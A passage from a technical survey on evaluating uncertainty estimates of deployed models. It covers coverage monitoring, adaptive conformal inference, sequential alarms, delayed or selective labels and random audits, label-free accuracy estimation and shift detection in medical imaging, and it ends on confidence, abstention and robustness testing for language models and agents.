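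Outcomes arrive within days or weeks and are public, though they change somewhat as hospitals send in late reports. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) therefore compares the data available when teams made their estimates with the data available at scoring. Public archives prevent a team from quietly replacing a bad forecast, and a body such as the WMO or the CDC chooses the rules and keeps the records.

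Thirty teams can forecast the same week's influenza admissions, but in medical imaging, two hospitals rarely scan the same patient for the same decision, and no organization can change that. Differences between hospitals' scores therefore partly reflect differences between their patients. Each hospital could compare several methods on its own patients. It could also upload tables of scores and counts, as the weather centres do. Patients' images would stay in the hospital, although outsiders would have to trust that it had calculated the scores and counts correctly.

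### Coverage in windows and subgroups

An average over a long record can hide a serious failure. Suppose a hospital issues 10,000 prediction intervals with a stated coverage of 90%. The first 9,500 cover 92.6% of outcomes, and the last 500, after a software update, cover 40%. Together, the intervals cover 8,797 + 200 = 8,997 outcomes, or about 90%, which matches the stated coverage.

Windowed coverage is the share of hits among the most recent w cases:

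C_w(t) = (1/w) Σ_{s=t−w+1}^{t} 1[y_s lies in the interval for case s]

A short window reacts faster to a failure but varies more by chance. If true coverage is 90% and the cases are independent, coverage over a window of w cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/w). The table shows how many cases it takes, on average, for windowed coverage to drop by two standard errors after a sudden failure.

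| Window w | Two standard errors | Cases needed if coverage falls to 40% | Cases needed if coverage falls to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.5 points | 9 | never drops that far |
| 100 | 6.0 points | 12 | never drops that far |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 27 | 269 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 38 | 380 |

A window of 50 detects a collapse soonest but is too noisy to show a fall to 85%. A hospital could monitor a short and a long window together.

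These figures understate the uncertainty if misses cluster. Suppose neighbouring misses have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each additional case between them. The variance of windowed coverage then roughly triples, and the standard error for 100 cases rises from 3.0 to 5.2 points. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) studies data with long memory, in which correlations fade too slowly for any fixed correction of this kind to be enough. In its example, 90% intervals for electricity demand cover only 85% of outcomes in the next evaluation window. Whether that shortfall indicates failure depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

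Subgroup coverage is the share of hits within a group such as children. If children make up 2% of patients and their coverage is 70%, overall coverage is only 0.4 points lower than it would be if theirs were 90%. A window of 500 patients contains about ten children, so the standard error of their coverage is 9.5 points even if their true coverage is 90%. A hospital therefore needs longer windows for small groups and will notice failures in them later.

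*conformalForecast* (2026), a paper about forecasting software, points out that correct long-run coverage doesn't imply correct coverage in every window, or of a whole forecast path at once. For example, if seven daily intervals each have 90% coverage and miss independently, all seven contain the actual values in only 48% of weeks.

The same trade-off affects how much recent data a method should use to set its intervals. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) proves that, for T observations under gradual drift, the best calibration window grows in proportion to T^{2β/(2β+1)}, where β measures how smooth the drift is. With 10,000 observations and a constant factor of one, the best window is about 460 cases for β = 1 and 100 for rougher drift with β = 0.5. Because the formula assumes gradual drift, a hospital can't use it to prepare for a software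 update, which is an abrupt change.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Once outcomes arrive promptly, a model can use them to correct its intervals as well as to score them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a simple rule. Ordinary conformal prediction chooses a threshold from past errors that should give a miss rate of α. The adaptive version uses a working value αₜ in place of α and updates it after every outcome:

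αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The rule keeps αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below zero, the method returns an infinite interval, which can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If it exceeds one, the method returns an empty set, which always misses. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

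αₜ₊₁ at step T = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses)

Because the left side is bounded, the number of misses can't stray far from αT. Gibbs and Candès derive the bound

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

The bound holds for any sequence of data, including one that an opponent chooses. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, it is 0.181 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000. The 1,000-step figure is large mainly because it allows for intervals that are too wide. The same sum limits the number of excess misses to (α₁ + γ)/γ = 21, however long the sequence, so coverage is at least 87.9% after 1,000 steps and 89.8% after 10,000.

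Similar arithmetic applies to any window. If αₜ is 0.1 when the scanner update arrives, the next 500 intervals can miss at most 71 times (50 + 21), so their coverage is at least 85.8%. If a long run of easy cases has pushed αₜ up to its maximum, they can miss up to 252 times (50 + 202), and coverage could fall to just under 50%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream.

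Gibbs and Candès tested the method on 12 stocks, predicting how much each price would fluctuate the next day. They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would if each interval had an independent 90% chance of containing the outcome. The main text shows four of the stocks, chosen because fixed intervals clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, fixed intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis. Half of each 500-day window lies after the date it describes, so this measure can be used for later review but not for live alarms.

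In the main test, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted fluctuation. When they used the undivided error, coverage swung much further from 90% because the typical size of an error changed with the state of the market. A larger γ helps the method keep up with such changes but makes the intervals less stable.

A single αₜ also applies to every input, so the method may compensate for misses among children by widening the intervals for adults. Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, combine the online update with calibration that depends on the input. In their experiments, this narrowed the prediction sets and kept the long-run coverage.

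### Calibration without knowledge

Adaptive conformal inference can reach exactly 90% coverage with useless intervals. Suppose that, after a shift, every finite interval misses. The working value αₜ falls to zero, and the next miss lowers it to −0.0045. Nine infinite intervals then bring it back to zero, and the method returns another finite interval, which misses. This pattern repeats forever, so nine in every ten intervals contain the outcome, but none helps a doctor. A test should therefore report interval width and the share of infinite intervals over the same windows as coverage.

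Probability forecasts have the same problem. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster never randomizes, the opponent can prevent calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about the weather. Long-run calibration therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster understands the process being forecast.

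Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the gap between calibration and accuracy with an example in which it rains every second day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, and another always gives 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Checking calibration on subsequences also shows the second forecaster's error, since it rains on all the odd days, but only if somebody thinks to separate odd days from even ones.

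A comparison with a simple baseline doesn't require guessing the right subgroup. FluSight's baseline predicts last week's number with some added noise, and its WIS was 36% to 78% worse than the unweighted ensemble's in the three seasons. A hospital could use the recent frequency of pneumonia as its baseline.

### Alarms that allow constant checking

A hospital that checks coverage often enough will eventually see a bad result by chance. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of 20 checks when nothing is wrong. With 12 independent monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Checking the running total after every patient also leads to false alarms. The law of the iterated logarithm, which Dawid and Vovk also use as a criterion, implies that the total will eventually cross any threshold set at a fixed number of standard deviations.

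One remedy is to divide the permitted error rate among the checks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) considers giving check number i a share proportional to 1/i². If the total is 10%, the tenth check gets only 0.06%, so it needs very strong evidence. This method wastes information because it ignores the overlap between successive checks.

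Sequential tests avoid this waste, and one way to build them is through betting. Dawid and Vovk describe a gambler who starts with £1, never goes into debt and bets against the forecasts at odds the forecaster considers fair. If the forecasts are right, the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check the capital after every patient and sound an alarm at £20, while keeping the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

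To test 90% intervals, the gambler could multiply the capital by 2.8 after a miss and by 0.8 after a hit. If 10% of the intervals miss, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If coverage is only 40%, the capital typically passes £20 after about six patients. If coverage is 85%, these bets are too large and the capital shrinks. Smaller bets, with factors of 1.45 and 0.95, would make it grow, but it would take about 250 patients to reach £20.

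Podkopaev and Ramdas apply such methods to any bounded loss, which includes misses and the Brier score but excludes log loss. They argue that an alarm should react to harm and ignore harmless shifts. If the share of one class falls from 70% to 30% but the two classes are easy to tell apart, a classifier may work as well as before. Their test compares a lower limit L on the live loss, valid at all times at once, with an upper limit U on the loss measured before installation. It raises an alarm when

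L > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the user is willing to tolerate. The method needs outcomes for at least some cases, though these may come with a delay.

One experiment tested prediction sets with a target coverage of 90% on photographs with three strengths of artificial fog. The alarm was set to tolerate a five-point loss of coverage, and only the strongest fog consistently triggered it. The safeguards also make the test slow to react to moderate failures. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of five points, an alarm was therefore likely only once the live error rate was at least 7.5 points above the measured rate.

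When data keep drifting, the test checks the average loss since monitoring began, which can hide a late failure. In the record of 10,000 intervals, the overall miss rate never rises above about 10%, so a test that tolerates 15% would be unlikely to raise an alarm, even while the last 500 intervals miss 60% of outcomes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any test reaches its threshold, as a remedy. If each test has a false-alarm risk of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. A hospital that wants an average of at least 1,000 patients between false alarms would set δ to 0.001, so each gambler would need £1,000 instead of £20 to raise the alarm. Detecting a fall to 40% coverage would then take about 13 patients instead of six, and detecting a fall to 85% would take about 570 instead of 250.

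## Judging uncertainty when labels are late, partial or absent

A hospital can score each day's predictions before making the next day's only if it learns every outcome promptly. Often the true diagnosis comes weeks after the scan, staff follow up only some patients, or nobody ever establishes what was wrong. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) calls a finite delay "intermediate latency" and the permanent absence of labels "extreme latency". It notes that research on choosing which examples to label mostly assumes labels arrive immediately.

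### Late labels

Suppose the hospital scans 100 patients a day and confirms each diagnosis at a visit 30 days later. It will eventually have every label, but any method that learns from outcomes will react late. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) points out that, with a delay of d time steps, a model trained on labelled data is at least d steps behind. Adaptive conformal inference has the same problem. If a scanner update cuts coverage from 90% to 40%, the hospital will scan about 3,000 patients before the first of their labels arrives. About 1,800 of their prediction sets will miss the true diagnosis, compared with about 300 at 90% coverage.

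A delay also biases the scores if its length depends on the outcome. If a laboratory culture confirms pneumonia after three days, but only the 30-day visit can rule it out, all the early labels after the update are positive. A network that had started to predict pneumonia for everyone would look perfect. The hospital can avoid this bias by waiting until all the labels for each day's patients are due, then scoring those patients together.

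### When a decision determines who gets a label

Courts learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain why predictions are hard to evaluate when earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A similar problem in medicine, known for decades as verification bias, arises when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which scoring a model only on patients with known outcomes substantially biased estimates of its performance.

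An uncertainty estimate can cause this bias. Model B, from the earlier comparison of metrics, was right on 97% of the 700 images where its confidence was 0.99 and on 40% of the 300 where it was 0.60. If radiologists check only those 300, they find 180 errors but miss the 21 among the high-confidence images. If a software update then lowers accuracy on the high-confidence images to 80%, the errors among them rise to 140. Accuracy on the checked images is still 40%, so the hospital's records show no change.

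The 300 labels alone hardly narrow down the overall accuracy. The network was right on 120 of them, so its accuracy on all 1,000 images could be anything from 12%, if it was wrong on all 700 unlabelled images, to 82%, if it was right on all of them. Statisticians call such a result partial identification.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for an exact answer. First, among cases with the same recorded features, the chance of getting a label must not depend on the outcome. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. Checking only uncertain images violates the second condition. A doctor who orders a culture because the patient looks ill may violate the first, since the patient's appearance isn't in the image.

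### Random audits

The hospital can meet both conditions by choosing some confident cases at random and establishing their true diagnosis. If it knows the probability πᵢ with which it selects case i, it can estimate the average loss over all n cases as

R = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ ℓᵢ / πᵢ

where aᵢ is 1 if the case has a label and 0 otherwise, and ℓᵢ is the loss, such as 1 for an error. Horvitz and Thompson published this kind of weighting for surveys in 1952. A case with a 5% chance of selection counts 20 times, because it stands for 19 similar cases that nobody checked.

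After the update, the hospital still checks all 300 uncertain images and also audits 5% of the confident ones. It can expect to find about seven errors in 35 audits. Because it audits one in 20 confident images, each of these errors is given a weight of 20. The estimated number of errors is 180 + 7 × 20 = 320, or 32% of all images, which is the true error rate. Without the weights, the estimate would be 187 errors in 335 labels, or 56%. The audits also show the miscalibration, since only 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.99 are right.

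The weighted estimate is correct on average but noisy, with a standard error of about five percentage points in this example. Lower selection probabilities make it noisier, because each audited error then counts for more. The estimate becomes biased if staff replace an inconvenient patient with another or if some selected patients never return.

Hospitals can usually run audits, because a second reading or an extra test does not withhold care, but courts can't release random defendants to learn how they would behave. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

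Treatment can also make an outcome unobservable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes are known. It applies standard metrics to the clear cases and relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened in the others. Those guesses are imperfect, but an audit couldn't replace them.

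### How long an audit takes

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in coverage from p₀ = 90% to p₁ = 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The usual approximation for the number of labels is

n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the standard normal distribution for 5% and 80%. The result is about 69 labels. At five audits a day, the hospital selects enough patients in 14 days and then waits another 30 days for the last labels, so it gets the answer about 44 days after the fall. By then it has scanned 4,400 patients, and about 440 more of their prediction sets have missed than would have without the fall.

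| Coverage falls from 90% to | Labels needed | Audits a day | Days until the answer, 30-day delay | Days until the answer, 2-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 5 | 44 | 16 |
| 80% | 69 | 20 | 34 | 6 |
| 85% | 253 | 5 | 81 | 53 |
| 85% | 253 | 20 | 43 | 15 |

For the larger fall, a faster label helps more than extra audits. A second radiologist could supply one within two days, but would sometimes be wrong. The figures in the table are optimistic because they are for a single test that starts on the day of the fall. A hospital that doesn't know the day needs a sequential test, which usually takes more labels.

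Collecting enough labels takes much longer for small groups. If 2% of patients are children, five random audits a day include one child every ten days on average, so collecting 69 labels takes almost two years. The hospital can select children with higher probability and correct for this with the weights.

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose a different solution for small groups in tables of data. They train a generative model on the existing test data and use it to create additional artificial cases. In their experiments, this gave more accurate estimates for small groups than the real test data alone. To simulate a shift, they change how often some features occur and assume that the relation of everything else to those features stays the same. The artificial cases therefore can't reveal that this relation has changed since the hospital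 collected its data.

### Making a few labels go further

A hospital with 70 audited images may also have thousands of unlabelled ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label them and use the true labels to correct its mistakes. Their estimate of the average loss is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ + η [ (1/N) Σⱼ ℓ̃ⱼ − (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ̃ᵢ ]

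Here ℓ is the loss computed from true labels and ℓ̃ is the loss computed from machine-made ones. i runs over the n audited cases, j runs over the N unlabelled ones, and η sets the weight given to the machine-made labels.

Suppose 20% of the prediction sets for the audited patients miss the true label and 14% miss the machine-made label. Among the unlabelled patients, 12% of the sets miss the machine-made label. With η = 1, the estimate is 20 + (12 − 14) = 18%. The audited patients were apparently a little harder than average, and the estimate corrects for that.

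The estimate is unbiased however bad the labelling model is, but a bad one doesn't reduce the number of true labels needed. If the two kinds of loss have a correlation of 0.7 and unlabelled images are plentiful, the best η roughly halves the number of audits needed. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step come from the same distribution. With a 30-day delay, the hospital has only last month's true labels to correct this month's machine-made ones, and a new scanner may have made the labelling model less accurate too.

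### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest way to estimate a network's accuracy without labels from live use is to take its average confidence. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compare this estimate with several others, including their own method, average thresholded confidence.

Suppose the network is right on 90% of labelled images from the old scanner, with an average confidence of 95%. On unlabelled images from the new scanner, its average confidence is 88%.

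- Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 88%.
- The difference-of-confidences method subtracts the seven-point drop in confidence from the old accuracy, which gives 83%.
- Thresholded confidence first finds the value that 10% of the old images fall below, to match the old error rate. If that value is 0.70 and 25% of the new images fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

Garg and colleagues tested the estimates against the true labels of shifted datasets. The table shows the average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the original data. The thresholded method in these figures uses entropy instead of confidence.

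| Shift | Average confidence | Thresholded method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted photographs | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The thresholded method was better in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for a hospital that wants to detect a ten-point fall. Before using the method, the hospital would have to know that its new patients don't belong to an unfamiliar subtype, which is one of the things it wants to find out.

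### Why no label-free method works for every shift

Better statistics cannot remove this dependence on the type of shift. Suppose half the patients in the old data have pneumonia. A shadow appears on the images of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of the others. The network predicts pneumonia whenever it detects a shadow, so it is right for 80% of these patients.

In the new data, the share of images with a shadow rises from 60% to 84%. Shadows may have become more common but still indicate pneumonia as reliably as before (covariate shift). Or pneumonia may have become more common, rising to 90% of patients, but still produce shadows in the same share of cases (prevalence shift).

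| | Old data | New data, covariate shift | New data, prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a shadow | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy of the network | 80% | 77% | 88% |
| Share with pneumonia among patients with a shadow | 75% | 75% | 96% |
| Share without pneumonia among patients with no shadow | 88% | 88% | 44% |

Both explanations produce exactly the same images, so a label-free method must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one. The same is true of calibration, since a confidence of 88% that a patient without a shadow is clear of pneumonia is correct under covariate shift but twice as high as it should be under prevalence shift. Auditing about a dozen randomly chosen patients without a shadow would usually show which explanation was right.

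Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data is identifiable only when the assumptions about the shift fully determine how labels depend on inputs in that data. Anyone who knew that relation could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original problem.

### Checking confidence against itself

Using average confidence to judge an uncertainty estimate is circular. If the hospital substitutes average confidence for accuracy, the measured gap between confidence and accuracy is zero for every network, however overconfident.

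Thresholded confidence avoids this problem. In the scanner example, it indicates overconfidence of 88 − 75 = 13 points. But it works only if errors still have low confidence. If the new scanner makes the network confidently wrong, fewer images fall below the threshold, and the estimated accuracy rises while the real accuracy falls. In Xia and colleagues' cough test, most methods became more certain in this way under one type of shift.

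Comparing uncertainty methods in this way is especially risky because, if each method's own confidence serves as the estimate of its accuracy, the most overconfident method can look the most accurate. A fair comparison needs evidence independent of the methods being compared, such as random audits.

### Estimates on real scanners

Medical images are a hard test for label-free estimation. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that corrects confidence separately for each class. A network trained mostly on healthy tissue tends to be overconfident about healthy tissue and underconfident about rare lesions, and a single correction for all classes can hide both errors. MOVAL's main version averages the results of three estimators.

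Li and colleagues evaluated MOVAL on six tasks in 6,572 test settings. For the three tasks of outlining organs or lesions, they created synthetic shifts with 24 operations at 83 settings. These include rotations of 5°, 15°, 25°, 90° and 180° and intensity offsets of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. They also tested on real scans from other scanners or hospitals. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of MOVAL's estimates of the Dice overlap score.

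| Task | Synthetic shifts | Real shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Heart (65 of the 83 settings) | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Prostate | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions after a stroke | 2.1 | 25.5 |

The synthetic tests roughly predicted the real error for the heart and prostate, but for brain lesions the real error was 12 times as large as in the synthetic tests. Li and colleagues report an average error of 7.7 points across the prostate and brain tasks, but this average combines three good results with one failure, so the failure is hard to see. MOVAL still did much better than uncorrected confidence, which was off by 51.8 points on the real brain scans.

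With nine labelled scans from the original scanner instead of one, the error on 42 synthetic shifts fell from 13.5 points to 0.5, but the error on real scanners fell only from 26.3 to 25.5. A developer who relied only on the synthetic results would have concluded that nine scans were enough.

One single estimator had an error of 16.8 points on the real brain scans, compared with 25.5 for the combined version, but a hospital couldn't have identified that estimator without labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that performance is "not identifiable in general" without assumptions, and recommend labelling a small sample from the new site when the shift may be severe. They also suggest manual review when the confidence scores disagree.

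### Following a gradual change

If data change slowly, a method can track the changes step by step instead of comparing new images directly with the original ones. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) matches each batch of images to the previous one by minimizing the total distance between matched images. Following these matches back to the labelled data gives each new image a set of probable labels. If the labels conflict, the performance estimate becomes uncertain. Once the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit, the method requests true labels for the images that contribute most to it.

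One test rotated handwritten digits by 180° over 20 steps, with 200 new images at each step. The estimated accuracy was off by 9.9 points on average, compared with 48.4 for thresholded confidence. Requesting labels reduced the error to 7.2. On gradually altered ImageNet photographs, the estimate was only slightly better than thresholded confidence (an error of 5.4 points against 6.6), and requesting labels reduced the error to 4.9.

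Koebler and colleagues also tested a real change over time with American yearbook portraits. A network learned to classify students as male or female from portraits taken between 1930 and 1934, then classified portraits from 1936 to 2013. Its accuracy was almost constant until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. Koebler and colleagues suggest that men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's in the 1930s. Theirs was the only method to follow the drop.

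The method's guarantee requires similar images in successive batches to have similar labels, and the possible error accumulates with each step. The method is therefore poorly suited to a scanner update that changes every image overnight. The experiments also supply the requested labels immediately, so they don't show how the method would perform with a 30-day delay.

Labelling only the most uncertain images reduces the amount of labelling. On three simple artificial datasets, the method needed 10 to 15 rounds of labelling over 100 steps, while random selection needed 22 to 35 and had similar errors. However, images with low uncertainty have no chance of being selected, so the weighted audit estimate can't be used. If the matching confidently assigns the wrong label to a group of images, those images are never selected for labelling and the error goes uncorrected. A monitoring system could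 guard against this by reserving part of its labelling budget for randomly chosen cases.

### Detecting a change is not detecting harm

A hospital can also test whether its images have changed, which doesn't require estimating accuracy. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* compares three such tests in a simulation with 130,486 images of the retina. The best one trains a second network to tell old images from new ones. If that network does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two sets differ.

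The researchers simulated shifts by selecting patients or images. With 500 training images and 500 test images from both the original and the shifted data, the best test always detected a shift to lower-quality images or to patients with other eye diseases. For images too poor to use, 100 training images and about 50 test images were enough. A shift to female patients only was much harder to detect. Even with 30,000 training images, the test detected it in 79% of trials.

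How easily the test detected a shift had little to do with how much the shift mattered. The monitored network found 66% of cases of diabetic eye disease needing a specialist in both women and men. A shift to women only would not have changed that rate, so an alarm would have been unnecessary. Among patients with other eye diseases, the network found more of the cases (82%, compared with 58% among the rest) but was less accurate overall. The hospital can't determine from the test whether a shift toward such patients is good or bad. The share of cases found also ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so some changes in the patient population would do real harm.

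*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) criticizes ordinary shift tests for failing to separate harmful changes from harmless ones, and proposes a label-free test for a rise in errors. Zhang and colleagues object that label-free tests with guarantees require assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to check. Using such tests to judge uncertainty estimates is again circular, because calibration is part of what is being judged.

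Harm can also occur without any change in the images. If the hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, many of the network's answers become wrong, but a test that compares images cannot detect this. An alarm from an input test is a good reason to increase random audits from five to 20 a day, which would shorten the wait in the earlier example from 44 days to 34. But the five daily audits have to continue when there is no alarm, because only they can reveal a change in how pneumonia is diagnosed.

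## Confidence and abstention in language models and agents

A hospital can check its pneumonia network's predictions against a short list of possible diagnoses, but language models answer in free text, and two correct answers may share no words. Agents, which are language models that take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking, may go through dozens of steps before anyone learns whether the task succeeded.

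### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

A language model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Five tokens at 90% each give 59%, and 20 give 12%, so a long answer looks less certain than a short one even if every token has the same probability.

Researchers can also have the model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. If a model gives these wordings four, three and three times, the entropy of the wordings is 1.57 bits, which suggests doubt. Semantic entropy is zero in this case because it groups answers by meaning first. However,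 it would also be zero if the model named the same wrong city ten times. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as generating one.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, for example from 0 to 100. This works even if the provider hides the token probabilities, but the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer.

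### Who marks the answers

Testing any of these estimates requires marking each answer right or wrong. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers and found that 61 used software to mark answers, but only 14 of those 61 checked the software against human judgement. Some programs count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, while others ask a second language model. The choice can greatly affect the results. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a word-overlap rule marked 25.9% of answers correct and left 36.5% undecided, while a model judge marked 54.6% of answers to the same questions correct.

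Even random marking errors distort the results. Suppose a fraction a of the answers marked correct are really wrong, and a fraction b of those marked wrong are really correct. If the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty estimate, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.82 and one of 0.60 falls to 0.58. The better estimate loses more but still ranks first. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that rankings become biased when the marking errors are correlated with the uncertainty estimate.

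Ilia and Aziz compared seven uncertainty estimates on 300 questions, using human marks as the standard, and observed large changes in rank between good and bad automated judges. For one Llama model on ambiguous questions, the best estimate had an average rank of 1.4 under good judges and 6.4 under bad ones. Each setting had only 100 questions, so some of the reordering may be due to chance, but a fall from near first to near last is hard to explain by chance alone.

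Santilli and colleagues recommend using model judges, which they found agreed best with human marks on 450 answers. They also advise checking the judge against people before applying it to a new task. This matters because, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using the same correction for judge errors on two models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence.

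### Answer length

Word-overlap scores and the probability of the whole answer both often favor short answers, so using the scores to test the probability as an uncertainty estimate inflates its AUROC. Santilli and colleagues found that counting an answer's characters or tokens competed with uncertainty methods when answers were marked by word overlap, but came last when models judged them.

Output length can also help predict whether an answer is correct, because models tend to write more on hard mathematics problems. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length alone predicted correctness on open-ended mathematics with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave 0.807 for one model, but only 0.474 after controlling for length. Length predicted correctness less well on unfamiliar kinds of question in all eight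 models tested, so it may fail when users' questions change.

The size of the effect varies between papers. In *U-Space* (2026), length alone reached an AUROC of 0.686, one point below the best conventional method, but fell to 0.524 once the test controlled for length. *UMAS* (2026), which studies groups of agents, sorts tasks into four bands by length and computes the AUROC within each. Within these bands, length alone fell from 0.663 to 0.560, while the paper's own method still reached 0.693. In *Pinocchio* (2026), length alone reached only 0.566 even without a control for length. An evaluation protocol should therefore report the score for length alone and compare methods on answers of similar length.

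### Radiology cases with an "I don't know" option

RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, scores accuracy and stated confidence together. The lab published the first version in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the new version tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The models had to either name a diagnosis and rate their confidence from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know".

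A correct high-confidence diagnosis earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing cases over to a person. Several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight and specialized medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

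The same total score can come from very different numbers of errors. If a fully confident diagnosis gains ten points when correct and loses ten when wrong, a reader could score 1,000 with 150 correct and 50 wrong diagnoses, or with 100 correct diagnoses, 100 abstentions and no misdiagnosed patients.

If gains and losses match at every confidence level, the rule also rewards exaggerated confidence. A diagnosis with probability p of being right and s points at stake has an expected score of s(2p − 1). At p = 60%, staking all ten points earns two on average, while staking five earns one. The best strategy is to claim full confidence whenever p exceeds 50% and abstain otherwise, so the score is not a proper scoring rule. It tests whether a model can tell better-than-even diagnoses from the rest, and it weights the harm of a confident error the same as the benefit of a correct diagnosis.

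### What replaces rotation and brightness

Researchers can rotate an X-ray by 10° without changing the diagnosis, and the angle measures how much the image changed. Text has no direct equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request and there is no agreed unit for the distance between two wordings. Agents also depend on tools and users, and both can change while the request stays the same.

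*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by members of the team behind Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), describes a set of substitutes. In its test, a language model rewords each task five times in one of four styles, which range from "mild" (synonyms and formality) to "naturalistic" (typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments). The test also renames the fields in tools, so that "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", and rewrites times such as 14:00 as 2:00 PM. For customer service tasks, a simulated customer can write in a different style.

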